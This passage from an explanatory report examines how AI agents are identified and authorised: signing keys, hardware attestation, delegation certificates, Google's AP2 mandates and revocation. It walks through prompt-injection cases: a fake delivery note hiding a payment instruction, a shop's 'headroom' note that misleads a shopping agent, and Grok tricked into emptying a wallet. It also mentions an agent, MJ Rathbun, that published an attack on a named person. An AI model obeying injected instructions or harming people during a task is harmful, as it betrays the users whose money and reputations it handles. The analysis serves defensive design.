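| A key | Someone used that private key | Who holds the key, and everything about the agent |
| The location where an operator publishes keys (Web Bot Auth) | Whoever controlled that location endorsed the key | The keys, the model, the instructions and the owner of the domain |
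| A domain name with a version number (ANS) | The other party has the key registered for that name | Anything the operator changes without registering a new version |
| A running copy | Which process or chat session acted | What the agent has read since it started |
| A model version | Which trained model produced the output | The instructions, the tools and the operator |
| An operator's account | Which customer a platform was serving | Who has the login, and which of the customer's agents acted |
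| A legal person | Whom a court could hold responsible | Every technical detail of the agent |

Different people need different rows of this table. A website operator who only wants to slow down a crawler that makes too many requests needs only the location of the crawler's keys. The lamp shop's customer needs a legal person to claim damages from. Flanagan adds that a service can sometimes confirm an agent's authority without learning who granted it.

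Most of these identifiers stay the same when an agent changes in important ways. Suppose that on Saturday the lamp shop's contractor switches the support bot to a cheaper model and adds a line to SOUL.md telling it to name customers who cheat. The bot still signs with the same key, so every check succeeds and the bot keeps any reputation it built under the old model.

Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, deal with this by identifying a whole deployment. Their identity for an agent includes:

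- the model and its version
- the software around the model and its policy settings
- the tools the agent can use
- its credentials and role
- the environment it runs in
- the accountable owner
- the time when this configuration was in force

A new model, an extra tool or wider credentials can void or narrow earlier assurances about the agent. Hsu and colleagues wrote for banks, which have staff to maintain such records. More simply, the contractor could compute a digest of the instruction files and include it, with the model's name, in a signed part of each request. Web Bot Auth permits such extra signed fields. The signature would prove that someone with the operator's key made the statement, but the statement could still be false.

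### Reports signed by hardware

Hardware attestation is one way to test a claim about which software a machine has loaded. A protected part of the computer computes a digest of the loaded software and signs a report containing it, using a key that traces back to the hardware's manufacturer. The checker verifies the signature and compares the digest with the one expected for the approved software. The report can also include a public key whose private half never leaves the protected area. Unless the hardware has a flaw, later signatures made with that private key must have come from that machine.

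Tying an agent's keys to hardware would make them much harder to steal and would help to tell copies of the agent apart. Otsuka and colleagues point out that people can copy a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and run many copies at once, and that nobody can guarantee an instance is unique without tying it to hardware.

Attestation reveals much less about what the agent will do. Otsuka and colleagues describe credentials for running processes as authenticating "the container and not the content". In the lamp shop case, a report from the contractor's rented server could cover the agent software and its instruction files. It wouldn't cover the model, which runs on the AI company's machines, unless that company supplied its own report. Files that the agent may edit are also a problem, because any edit to SOUL.md changes the digest, whether it is harmless or malicious.

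The report wouldn't show a prompt injection, because the injection arrives as ordinary input after the software has loaded. A perfect report from xAI's servers would have confirmed that the genuine Grok model was running when it wrote the reply that emptied the wallet in May 2026.

*Binding Agent ID* (2025) starts from a similar complaint, that a key doesn't guarantee who the operator is or which code is running. Its prototype combines a biometric check of the operator, identity records on a blockchain and a cryptographic proof that a particular program ran. The proof removes the need to trust a chip's manufacturer. The system would have helped identify MJ Rathbun's operator, but only if the operator had agreed to use it. Even then, a fingerprint taken when an agent starts doesn't show whether the same person ordered what the agent published two days later.

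### Stolen and shared keys

If someone steals an agent's key, Web Bot Auth has no way to cancel it immediately. The operator can only remove the key from the published list, and each site keeps accepting it until its copy of the list expires.

The draft's sample list lets sites keep a copy for one day (86,400 seconds). A site that fetched the list just before the operator removed the stolen key could accept the thief's signatures for almost 24 more hours. Setting the period to five minutes would reduce the delay to about five minutes, but sites would have to fetch the list more often. Meunier and Major say that only short signature lifetimes act faster. Those help against someone who has copied a signature, but a thief with the key can make new signatures.

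Shared keys are probably a more common problem than stolen ones. Otsuka and colleagues cite figures showing that 21.9% of organisations treat agents as separate identities, while more than twice as many run them on shared API keys. Meunier and Major advise giving each automated client its own key, and they advise an operator with two agents to publish separate lists if it wants others to tell them apart. A contractor running bots for twenty shops would need twenty keys and twenty lists. Setting these up is tedious, but software can do nearly all of it.

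Large platforms deliberately use the same key to sign requests for many customers. Cloudflare's *The age of agents* defines "signed agents" as agents that end users direct but whose requests the underlying platform signs. Rijo reports that Amazon's browser service for agents signs with a single key, and that Amazon plans separate keys for customers. An investigator could trace a signature made with the shared key to Amazon, but would need Amazon's records to identify the customer, much as they would need an exchange's records to identify who made a payment from one of its wallets.

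Shared keys are also a problem for websites, because blocking one abusive user may mean blocking everyone on the same platform. *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (Rijo, 2026) describes a remedy that Cloudflare offered its customers in November 2026, a code called a "Hashed User ID" that stands for one user's account. A site can use the code to act against that account without affecting the agent's other users. The site doesn't need the user's name to do this, but an injured person would need it and would have to get it from the company that runs the agent.

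### Agents that look like their users

All these designs depend on agents identifying themselves. But an agent can also work in its user's browser, where the user is already logged in. Loosemore (2026) explains in the briefing *Know Your Agent* that the website may then receive the same cookies, account details and device signals as it would from the user. Software that looks for robotic behaviour sometimes detects such agents, but it can't reliably establish whether the user gave permission.

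Meunier and Major state that a missing signature is no evidence that the sender is a person, a program or someone trying to hide. Cloudflare's position paper of November 2026 proposes a coalition to develop standards for agent identity. It mainly concerns agents hosted away from the user's device and treats local agents such as OpenClaw separately. MJ Rathbun appears to have been an OpenClaw agent, so the best-developed proposals might well not have covered it.

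Nobody has a good count of undeclared agents. Loosemore cites a 4,700% rise in visits to US shops from generative AI services in the year to July 2025, but the rise was from a tiny base and most of these visitors were people following links. He advises services to treat a valid login as evidence that someone controls the account, not as proof that a human performed the action. Evidence of whether the person or the agent clicked is more likely to be in the agent's session transcripts on the user's device.

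### Privacy and multiple identities

Flanagan worries mainly about the people who use agents. She imagines someone who asks an agent to book a flight that suits a medical condition, stays within a budget and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. An airline needs only part of this information. If several services could recognise the same agent, or connect it to the same user, they could piece the rest together. An agent's instructions can also reveal more than ordinary browsing, because they include the person's goal.

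Meunier and Major reply that a key should stand for a company, a role or an automated service, and never for an individual. This protects OpenAI's users well, since very many of them share one signing service, but it protects someone who runs an agent at home much less. If only one person uses a domain, every site that sees its signature can recognise that person's agent, even without knowing their name.

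If users are anonymous, a blocked user can come back under a new identity. Meunier and Major accept that nothing stops an agent from abandoning one key location and setting up another. Cloudflare describes the choice as "decentralized, anonymous, accountable — pick two". Sites can partly protect themselves by giving newcomers less access until they have built up a record, but this is unfair to honest newcomers, and a patient attacker can build up many records at once.

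Anonymous tokens are more promising for some uses. In a system called Privacy Pass, an issuer first checks the visitor, for example with a puzzle, then issues a limited number of tokens. The visitor uses up one token when visiting a site. The site can tell that the token is genuine but can't use it to link the visit to any other.

Cloudflare handles billions of these tokens a day, mostly for services that hide users' network addresses. But if someone receives 100 tokens and behaves badly after using two, the system can't cancel the other 98. Cloudflare is helping to develop newer tokens that could prove a good history with a service without revealing whose it is. *Cloudflare teams up with Chrome, Firefox, and Edge* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company is also working with Mozilla, Google and Microsoft on PACT, a protocol for verifying legitimate traffic without tracking users.

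Anonymous tokens can limit abuse, but by design they make it harder to trace whoever used them. That tradeoff is reasonable for reading a news site but poor for an agent that publishes accusations about named people. If GitHub had accepted an anonymous token in place of an account, Scott Shambaugh would have had even less information for tracing the agent.

For consequential actions, the better compromise is to link the agent to a real person but keep that link private. As *Infrastructure for AI Agents* notes, binding an agent to a legal identity doesn't require making that identity public. The company that runs the agent could keep the user's name and release it under a court order, with the protections that already apply to anonymous speakers. The drawback is that this creates a large, sensitive record of who uses which agent, and such records can be exposed, as Moltbook's database was.

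Cloudflare also warns that, under its own proposals, websites that can ask for proof of one thing could start asking for others, such as an approved device, and shut out people with older or unusual equipment. It suggests judging proposals by whether anyone, anywhere, can still build their own device and browser and use the web. Requiring hardware attestation for ordinary browsing would fail that test. Requiring it for an agent that moves a bank's money would affect far fewer people and is much easier to defend.

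### Know Your Agent

Even a verified agent can behave badly. Cloudflare's *Continuous accountability for Verified bots* (2026) describes a system that keeps checking whether identified bots respect a site's stated preferences and slow down when the site signals that they are sending too many requests. This is sensible for crawlers, whose offences are mostly small and frequent, but it is little use against an agent that does serious harm once.

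Loosemore's "Know Your Agent" approach, whose name echoes the "know your customer" checks that banks make, adds limits on the action itself. Before doing anything consequential for an agent, a service checks the operator's signature, then whether the person's permission covers this exact action, and then its own limits, which might include a spending cap and fresh confirmation for anything unusual. Afterwards the service issues a receipt so the person can see what happened and challenge it.

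Loosemore summarises the signature check as "No signature, no entry". That rule makes sense for an entrance reserved for agents. On an ordinary website, it would shut out human customers, who don't sign their requests. Services that drop the rule to let those customers in will also admit undeclared agents. The limits on the action therefore have to work without proof of identity, which is why Loosemore makes them half of the approach.

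A request for confirmation is useful only if it reaches the person through a channel where the agent can't answer it. An agent with access to the user's email could approve its own purchase by clicking the confirmation link. A cap works best when it applies to whatever is at risk rather than to each identity. One person with 50 identities can take $1,000 from a shop that gives each new customer $20 of credit, but a wallet limited to $500 a day pays out no more than that however many identities ask.

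Some harm also can't be undone. A bank can sometimes reverse a payment, but deleting a defamatory post doesn't change what people have already read. Delaying such posts or having a human review them before publication would help more than a receipt. Loosemore considers early payment schemes a sign that the approach can work, but doesn't know whether it will suit benefits, health care or housing.

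Bankr's default daily limit would have prevented nearly all of the loss from Grok's wallet in May 2026 if it had applied to that wallet. An identity check would not have prevented any of it, because the order came from the @grok account. Bankr lacked evidence that anyone entitled to spend the tokens had authorised the payment.

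## Verifying who authorised the agent

A delegation certificate is meant to supply the evidence that Bankr lacked. It is a signed statement in which a principal allows a named agent to take specified actions until a set time. When the agent sends a request, the service checks it against the certificate and refuses anything the principal did not allow, a check that Web Bot Auth does not include.

### Three linked tokens

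Several later designs cite a scheme that South, Marro and colleagues (2025) set out in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*. It extends OAuth 2.0, the protocol that lets a calendar app read someone's bookings from an airline without learning their password, and OpenID Connect, which adds information about who logged in. A company such as Google vouches for the login and is known as the OpenID provider. The scheme has three tokens:

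- The user's identity token comes from the provider and is the same kind that people already use for everyday logins.
- The agent's token identifies the agent. It can also list the agent's abilities, limitations and connections to other systems.
- The delegation token carries the user's signature and states what the agent may do, when the permission expires and where to check whether the user has withdrawn it. It also refers to the other two tokens, for example by including a digest of each.

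The user logs in to the provider, registers the agent there and signs the delegation token. When the agent later contacts a service, the service checks all three tokens and confirms that they belong together. A thief can't combine a permission that Ada Marlow signed for her bookkeeping agent with another agent's token, because that token's digest wouldn't match.

Registration could happen automatically when someone creates an agent with an AI company, and that company could also act as the provider. South and colleagues describe the scheme but report no tests of it.

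### A certificate for a wallet

Suppose the lamp shop's owner wants an agent to pay three suppliers from a wallet of tokens. Her certificate could look like this.

| Field | Entry | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer | The owner's public key | Shows whose permission this is |
| Agent key | The payment agent's public key | Stops other agents from using the certificate |
| Permitted action | Sending tokens from the shop's wallet | Rules out anything else, such as changing the wallet's settings |
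| Limits | 100 tokens per transfer, and only to the addresses of the glassmaker, the cable supplier and the courier | Restricts the size and destination of each payment |
| Expiry | 24 hours after signing | Ends the permission even if the owner forgets about it |
| Revocation address | A web address that reports whether the certificate is still in force | Lets the owner withdraw it early |
| Signature | The owner's, covering every field above | Reveals any later change |

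The service that holds the wallet's keys makes these checks before it pays:

1. The owner's signature on the certificate is valid, and her key belongs to someone entitled to spend from this wallet.
2. The request has a valid signature from the agent key in the certificate.
3. The certificate has not expired.
4. The revocation address reports that the certificate is still in force.
5. The action, amount and recipient are within the limits.
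6. The request's unique number is new. The service records the number as it pays.

The service has to check the certificate's signature first, because until that check passes, it has no basis for relying on any other field. A forger could fill in the address of a revocation server that always reports the certificate as unrevoked.

Now suppose a stranger tricks the agent, as happened in the Grok wallet loss, into requesting a transfer of 3 billion tokens to the stranger's address. The agent signs the request with its own key, so the first four checks pass. The fifth fails because the amount is 30 million times the limit and the stranger isn't on the list, so the service refuses to pay even though every signature is valid.

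Next, the stranger sends the agent a fake delivery note with a hidden instruction to pay the courier 90 tokens. This request passes all six checks. The certificate still helps, because the loss is small and the money went to a company the owner knows and can ask for a refund. But the service's record of this payment looks the same as a record of payment for a real delivery.

The certificate also doesn't limit total spending. If the agent kept obeying such instructions and made one 90-token payment a minute, it would spend 129,600 tokens in 24 hours. The owner could add a daily limit of 300 tokens, but the service would then have to keep a running count, because a signed certificate can't record what the agent has already spent.

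### Passing the permission on

If the payment agent delegates the courier's bills to a delivery agent, it signs a new certificate for the delivery agent's key and attaches the owner's certificate. The service can then trace the permission back to the owner.

If the new certificate allows 150 tokens per transfer, the service must refuse it, because the payment agent may send only 100 and can't grant authority it doesn't have. Otherwise, anyone who had tricked the payment agent could bypass the owner's limit by getting it to create another key pair, call that a second agent and grant it 150 tokens or any larger amount.

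At every link in the chain, the newer certificate has to satisfy three conditions:

new limit ≤ old limit

new recipients ⊆ old recipients

new expiry ≤ old expiry

The symbol ⊆ means that everyone on the new list is also on the old one. A certificate for 80 tokens to the courier, valid until six o'clock that evening, would pass the check if the owner had allowed the payment agent to delegate its permission.

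Saavedra Martinez (2026), in *Interoperable Architecture for Digital Identity Delegation for AI Agents with Blockchain Integration*, builds this narrowing rule into a general conceptual architecture. The verifier accepts a request only if everything it considers is in order: the credentials, proof that the agent controls its keys, the ordered chain of grants, the verifier's own policy and the latest revocation status.

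In existing systems, the issuer's own policy is often all that stops a later link in the delegation chain from exceeding the authority of an earlier one, according to IETF's *Cross-Org Agent Delegation* (2026), an individual's draft with no official standing. An outside service then can't check the limit from the credentials it receives and has to trust the issuer.

South and colleagues suggest a more flexible method for agents in different organisations. One agent describes its restrictions in ordinary language, and the other translates them into precise permissions for its own system, such as read-only access to two columns of a table. The user or the first agent then approves the translation, which is recorded in a log. This helps when two companies organise their data differently, but an agent is a poor approver if a prompt injection can fool it. Ordinary code should still do any numerical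 comparisons, whatever the agents agree.

Narrowing each certificate doesn't enforce a shared spending limit either. If the owner sets a daily limit of 300 tokens, the payment agent could give two delivery agents 300 each. Both certificates obey the rule, but together the agents could spend 600. Zhou and Zhang's (2026) survey, *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, describes a system called Bounded Agents that tracks shared budgets and past actions. Its guarantee assumes that the system decides on requests one at a time, which a busy payment service may not do.

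### Google's signed mandates

Google introduced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in 2025 for agents that shop on people's behalf. Its specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, calls signed permissions "mandates". A Checkout Mandate shows the shop that the agent may buy the goods, and a Payment Mandate shows the payment companies that it may pay for them.

A user who is present approves the exact purchase. A user who will be away signs "open" mandates in advance. These contain the agent's public key and constraints such as a maximum price. When the agent finds something suitable, it signs "closed" mandates for that purchase with its own key. The shop and the payment companies then check the purchase against the user's constraints.

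The shop also signs the list of goods and prices, and both closed mandates contain a digest of that signed list, so nobody can use permission to pay for a lamp to pay for a television. Afterwards, the shop and the payment side issue signed receipts, each tied to its mandate by another digest. In a dispute, an investigator can recompute the digests and establish which purchase each party accepted. This is a much better record than a wallet transfer with a tag beside it, provided that somebody has kept it. The specification leaves storage and retrieval to others.

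The specification overstates the value of these documents as evidence of what the user and every other party saw. The protocol accepts signatures made with a trusted agent provider's key, so a "user-signed" mandate may be the provider's assurance that the user agreed. The user consents on a screen that no language model is allowed to run, but the signature doesn't show whether the user read the screen. The specification also does not cover delegation from one shopping agent to another.

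The *Agent Payments Protocol (AP2)* website raises the question of how a merchant can be sure that a request reflects what the user wanted. Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mandate*, conclude that valid signatures are not enough. They found no complete public deployment of AP2 to examine, so they built a testbed with five arrangements of agents and tools. They listed 48 threats, rated eight of them as high in at least one arrangement, and demonstrated attacks covering all eight.

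In one demonstration, a user asks for a camera for $50 or less. A dishonest shop adds a note to its catalogue that the purchase may need up to $80 of "headroom", and its pricing tool returns a range of $50 to $80 without naming who will receive the money. Part of the shopping agent should catch such differences, but an update to its prompt has made it more lenient, and it accepts the shop's explanation. The user sees the $80 ceiling described as headroom and approves it. The shop then charges $80, and every signature is valid.

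Several things have to go wrong for this attack to work, including a change to the agent's prompt and a user who accepts a ceiling above their own limit. The demonstration shows that such a charge is possible, but not how often one would occur. The severity ratings also assume no added safeguards. Planting misleading text before the user signs, for example, scores 7.2, just above the 7.0 threshold for a high rating.

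In the proposed repair, ordinary code compares the ceiling with the user's original limit and refuses a higher one unless the user explicitly agrees. The screen also shows the exact maximum and warns when the mandate names no recipient. Without this repair, the user could be worse off in a dispute than with no mandate, because the shop would have signed evidence that the user had agreed to $80.

Aviv and colleagues also describe online marketplaces where the mandate names only the marketplace, although a seller set the price and shipped the goods. An investigator would need the marketplace's own records to find the seller.

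### Using one permission twice

Someone who obtains a copy of a signed payment request could send it again, and faulty software might do so by accident when it retries after an error. The signature would still be valid. Without the sixth check in the wallet example, resending one 90-token request could empty the wallet before the certificate expired.

*Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols* (2026), by Lan, Kaul and colleagues at eBay, simulated such attacks on an early version of AP2. It compared a verifier that checked only the signature and expiry with a stricter one. The stricter verifier also accepted each mandate's unique number only once, and recomputed a digest of the task, agent, merchant and permitted scope so that nobody could use a mandate at a different shop.

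The simpler verifier caught none of the attacks, while the extended one caught all of them. The extended verifier also raised no false alarms in a test with a sample of 5,000. It needed both the unique number and the digest, because the number alone didn't stop someone from taking a mandate to another shop, and the digest alone didn't stop repeat use at the same shop.

The 0% and 100% results are unsurprising, because the simpler verifier had no check for these attacks and the extended one always rejects a number it has seen before. The verification time is more informative. At 10,000 requests a second, verification took about 3.7 milliseconds, including 2.5 to check the signature, which any verifier has to do. The extra protection therefore added only about 1.2 milliseconds, though the test used simulated agents and a mock shop.

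AP2 has since added its own defences against replay. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that their checks can't stop an attacker from manipulating a legitimate agent into getting a valid mandate and using it for the wrong purpose. The injected 90-token payment would pass their checks too.

### Authority inside a company

A certificate from the lamp shop's owner is fairly easy to interpret, because the shop's money is hers to spend. In a larger company, the service also needs to know whether the employee who signed had the authority to do so. In *Provable Authority*, Blackburn, Hines and colleagues (2026) describe a protocol from ChainIT, the company they run, for checking this.

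The protocol starts with a verified record of the company, which can refer to its registration, owners, officers and authorised representatives. A separate record lists who may act for the company and within what limits. In the paper's invented example, Jane, a finance director, may approve payments of up to $100,000, but those above $25,000 need a second approver. She lets a purchasing agent pay approved cloud-service suppliers up to $5,000 at a time and $25,000 a month, and forbids it to pass this authority on.

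The agent can pay a routine $3,800 invoice without asking anyone. When two $4,000 requests arrive together and only $5,000 of the monthly allowance is left, the system sets aside money for one and refuses the other, so the two payments can't exceed the allowance. A $50,000 payment to a new supplier needs approval from Jane and a second person.

Each approval applies to a digest of one exact payment, including the amount and destination account. The system then issues a single-use credential that expires within seconds or minutes. If a fraudster changes the supplier's bank details after Jane has approved the payment, the digest no longer matches and she has to approve it again. This would stop a common type of invoice fraud whether or not an agent was involved.

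The protocol keeps a permanent record of Jane's grant, but that record doesn't prove that the agent still has the authority. Jane may have since lowered the limit, or the company may have removed her own authority. The service therefore checks the agent's current authority before each payment. Investigators can use the old entries to establish what the agent was allowed to do on an earlier date.

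In *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026) instead tie the agent's authority to a human principal for a limited time, and combine this with checks on the agent's model and behaviour. They formally prove three security properties, including that the time limit is enforced. The proofs assume sound cryptography, and the threat model excludes stolen employee credentials, which are a likely way for a stranger to obtain a permission that looks genuine.

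| Design | What it connects | What it leaves for an investigator | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| South and colleagues | A logged-in user, an agent and a set of permissions | Three tokens, and possibly the address of a log | Design only |
| Saavedra Martinez | An agent and a chain of grants leading back to a trusted source | Digests summarising each verification | Conceptual design |
| AP2 | A user's approval, an agent's key and a shop's signed list of goods | Two mandates and two receipts | A replay simulation of an early version, and attacks on a purpose-built testbed |
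| Blackburn and colleagues | A company, its authorised staff, an agent and one exact payment | Linked records of the grant, decision, approvals and outcome | Design with an invented example |

### Withdrawing permission

If the lamp shop's owner discovers that someone has tricked the payment agent, she can revoke its certificate. But the delivery agent still has its own certificate, which may not have expired, and a service that checks only that certificate will keep paying. To stop the whole chain, the service has to check the status of every link back to the owner.

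An agent may also have permission from two people, for example if the shop's accountant has separately authorised the delivery agent. Zhou and Zhang describe VERA, a system that lets a shared agent continue as long as one independent chain of permission remains valid. This prevents one person from cutting off an agent that others rely on, but an owner who withdraws her permission may wrongly believe that she has stopped the agent. The service should therefore record which chain the agent used for each payment.

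Services often save the answer from a revocation address, which can delay a revocation just as saved key lists do in Web Bot Auth. Blackburn and colleagues put a limit on the age of a saved answer:

current time − time of the answer ≤ the smaller of two limits

The service can reuse an answer about whether a certificate has been revoked until the shorter of two time limits expires. One limit depends on how risky the payment is, and the organisation's policy sets the other. If the limits are 15 and 10 minutes, the service can rely on a 10:00 answer until 10:10, even if the owner revokes the certificate at 10:01. For risky payments, such as those to a new recipient, the protocol requires a fresh answer. Payments may therefore have to wait when the revocation service is down.

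Revocation can't recover money that has already been sent. Zhou and Zhang also warn that an agent may continue a delegated task after the agent above it has changed the plan, and that a queued message may go out after someone has withdrawn approval. The service should therefore check permission again just before it sends the payment or message. Blackburn and colleagues also want it to save the status answer and the time of the check. Otherwise, nobody could later establish whether the service had received notice that the certificate was revoked.

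### Standards work in November 2026

No agreed standard yet covers all of this. The OAuth working group held online meetings in September 2026 and scheduled more for October to discuss whether the protocol's assumptions still hold when software acts with less human involvement. Flanagan (2026) points out in *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become* that discussing a proposal doesn't mean the group has accepted it.

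The subject came up again at IETF 127, held in San Francisco from 14 to 20 November. *Do We Need New Protocols, or Better Architecture?* (Flanagan, 2026), a later guide to the proposals, describes two independent designs, both called AAuth. Dick Hardt's has become an input to work at the OpenID Foundation, while Jonathan Rosenberg and Pat White's would extend OAuth. An investigator who finds "AAuth" in a log will first have to work out which design it refers to. Another IETF group, which deals with the identity of running software, is working on AIMS, a system for managing AI agents' identities.

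A separate effort concerns the records that agents leave. In May 2026, Kühlewind's *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* requested an exploratory session on auditing agents that act across several services. IETF records show that the request was declined on 6 July, but Flanagan reports that an AUDIT session took place at the November meeting.

The accompanying draft, IETF's *Agent Auditing Architecture* (2026), is meant to let an auditor reconstruct "the full chain from user intent to execution". The audit record could show what the user typed or approved, which is usually the best available evidence of intent. In the camera buyer's case, however, the approval would have been misleading.

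Kieran Sweeney, an engineer who commented on the proposal, asked for guidance on chains in which one step relies on a cookie or an API key. The problem is likely to be common, because many organisations run agents on shared API keys. If the delivery agent used a saved login on the courier's website, the signed chain would stop there, and the courier would know only that somebody had used the shop's account.

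### Intent and authorship

A valid certificate shows that the principal's key permitted an action, but not that the principal wanted that particular action or that a model chose it. An operator with access to the agent's key could sign a request by hand, and the service would record it as the agent's.

South and colleagues reply that limits on accounts, files and money still contain the damage when someone tricks a model. They suggest that a service ask the user to confirm unusual requests, but only rarely, because people who are asked too often start approving without reading. Blackburn and colleagues similarly reserve human approval for payments outside the agent's ordinary limits, so nobody would review the injected 90-token payment.

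Certificates are less useful when an agent publishes than when it spends money. A certificate for MJ Rathbun could have named the account's operator and allowed the agent to publish on its blog. It would not have shown whether the operator ordered the attack on Scott Shambaugh, and no numerical limit separates fair criticism from defamation. The operator could have added "do not insult people", but South and colleagues consider instructions in ordinary language too ambiguous to enforce on their own. They would treat such instructions as guidance and rely on strict limits on what the agent can access. For an agent that publishes accusations, that would probably mean letting it draft posts but not publish them.

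### Shell companies and services that don't check

The name on a certificate may also be of little use to someone who has been harmed. South and colleagues allow a user to be identified by as little as an email account, which can be anonymous. Checking a company's registration is better, but a registered company can be a shell with no money and a director who knows nothing about the agent.

Blackburn and colleagues' protocol can include evidence of who owns a company, and they note that US sanctions checks may also have to trace indirect owners. This evidence helps only if the ownership records are right, and the paper lists incorrect or incomplete source data among its remaining risks. Ramil and colleagues suggest committing collateral in advance to back an agent's actions. Collateral would be more useful to a victim, who could recover at least some money even if the company had none.

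A certificate also offers no protection if a service doesn't check for it. South and colleagues accept that their scheme depends partly on other parties enforcing its limits, and they argue for building on login systems that many services already use. They also suggest that websites use robots.txt, the file that lists where automated visitors may go, to direct agents to an entry point that accepts credentials. But obeying that file is voluntary, and an agent working in its user's browser could use the ordinary entry point.

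The law may hold a principal responsible for actions that the certificate doesn't authorise. South and colleagues explain the doctrine of apparent authority, under which a principal can be responsible for what an outsider reasonably believed the agent was authorised to do. If the lamp shop's agent promised a supplier 150 tokens, the owner might have to pay even though the wallet service would refuse the transfer. Her position would be stronger if the supplier had seen the 100-token limit before agreeing. How courts will apply this doctrine to AI agents is still uncertain.

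Services that hold money have the most to gain from requiring certificates, because they can refuse to pay without one. If Bankr had required one, Grok's wallet would not have lost its tokens to a stranger, though it might never have been able to pay anyone, because nobody at xAI administered it.
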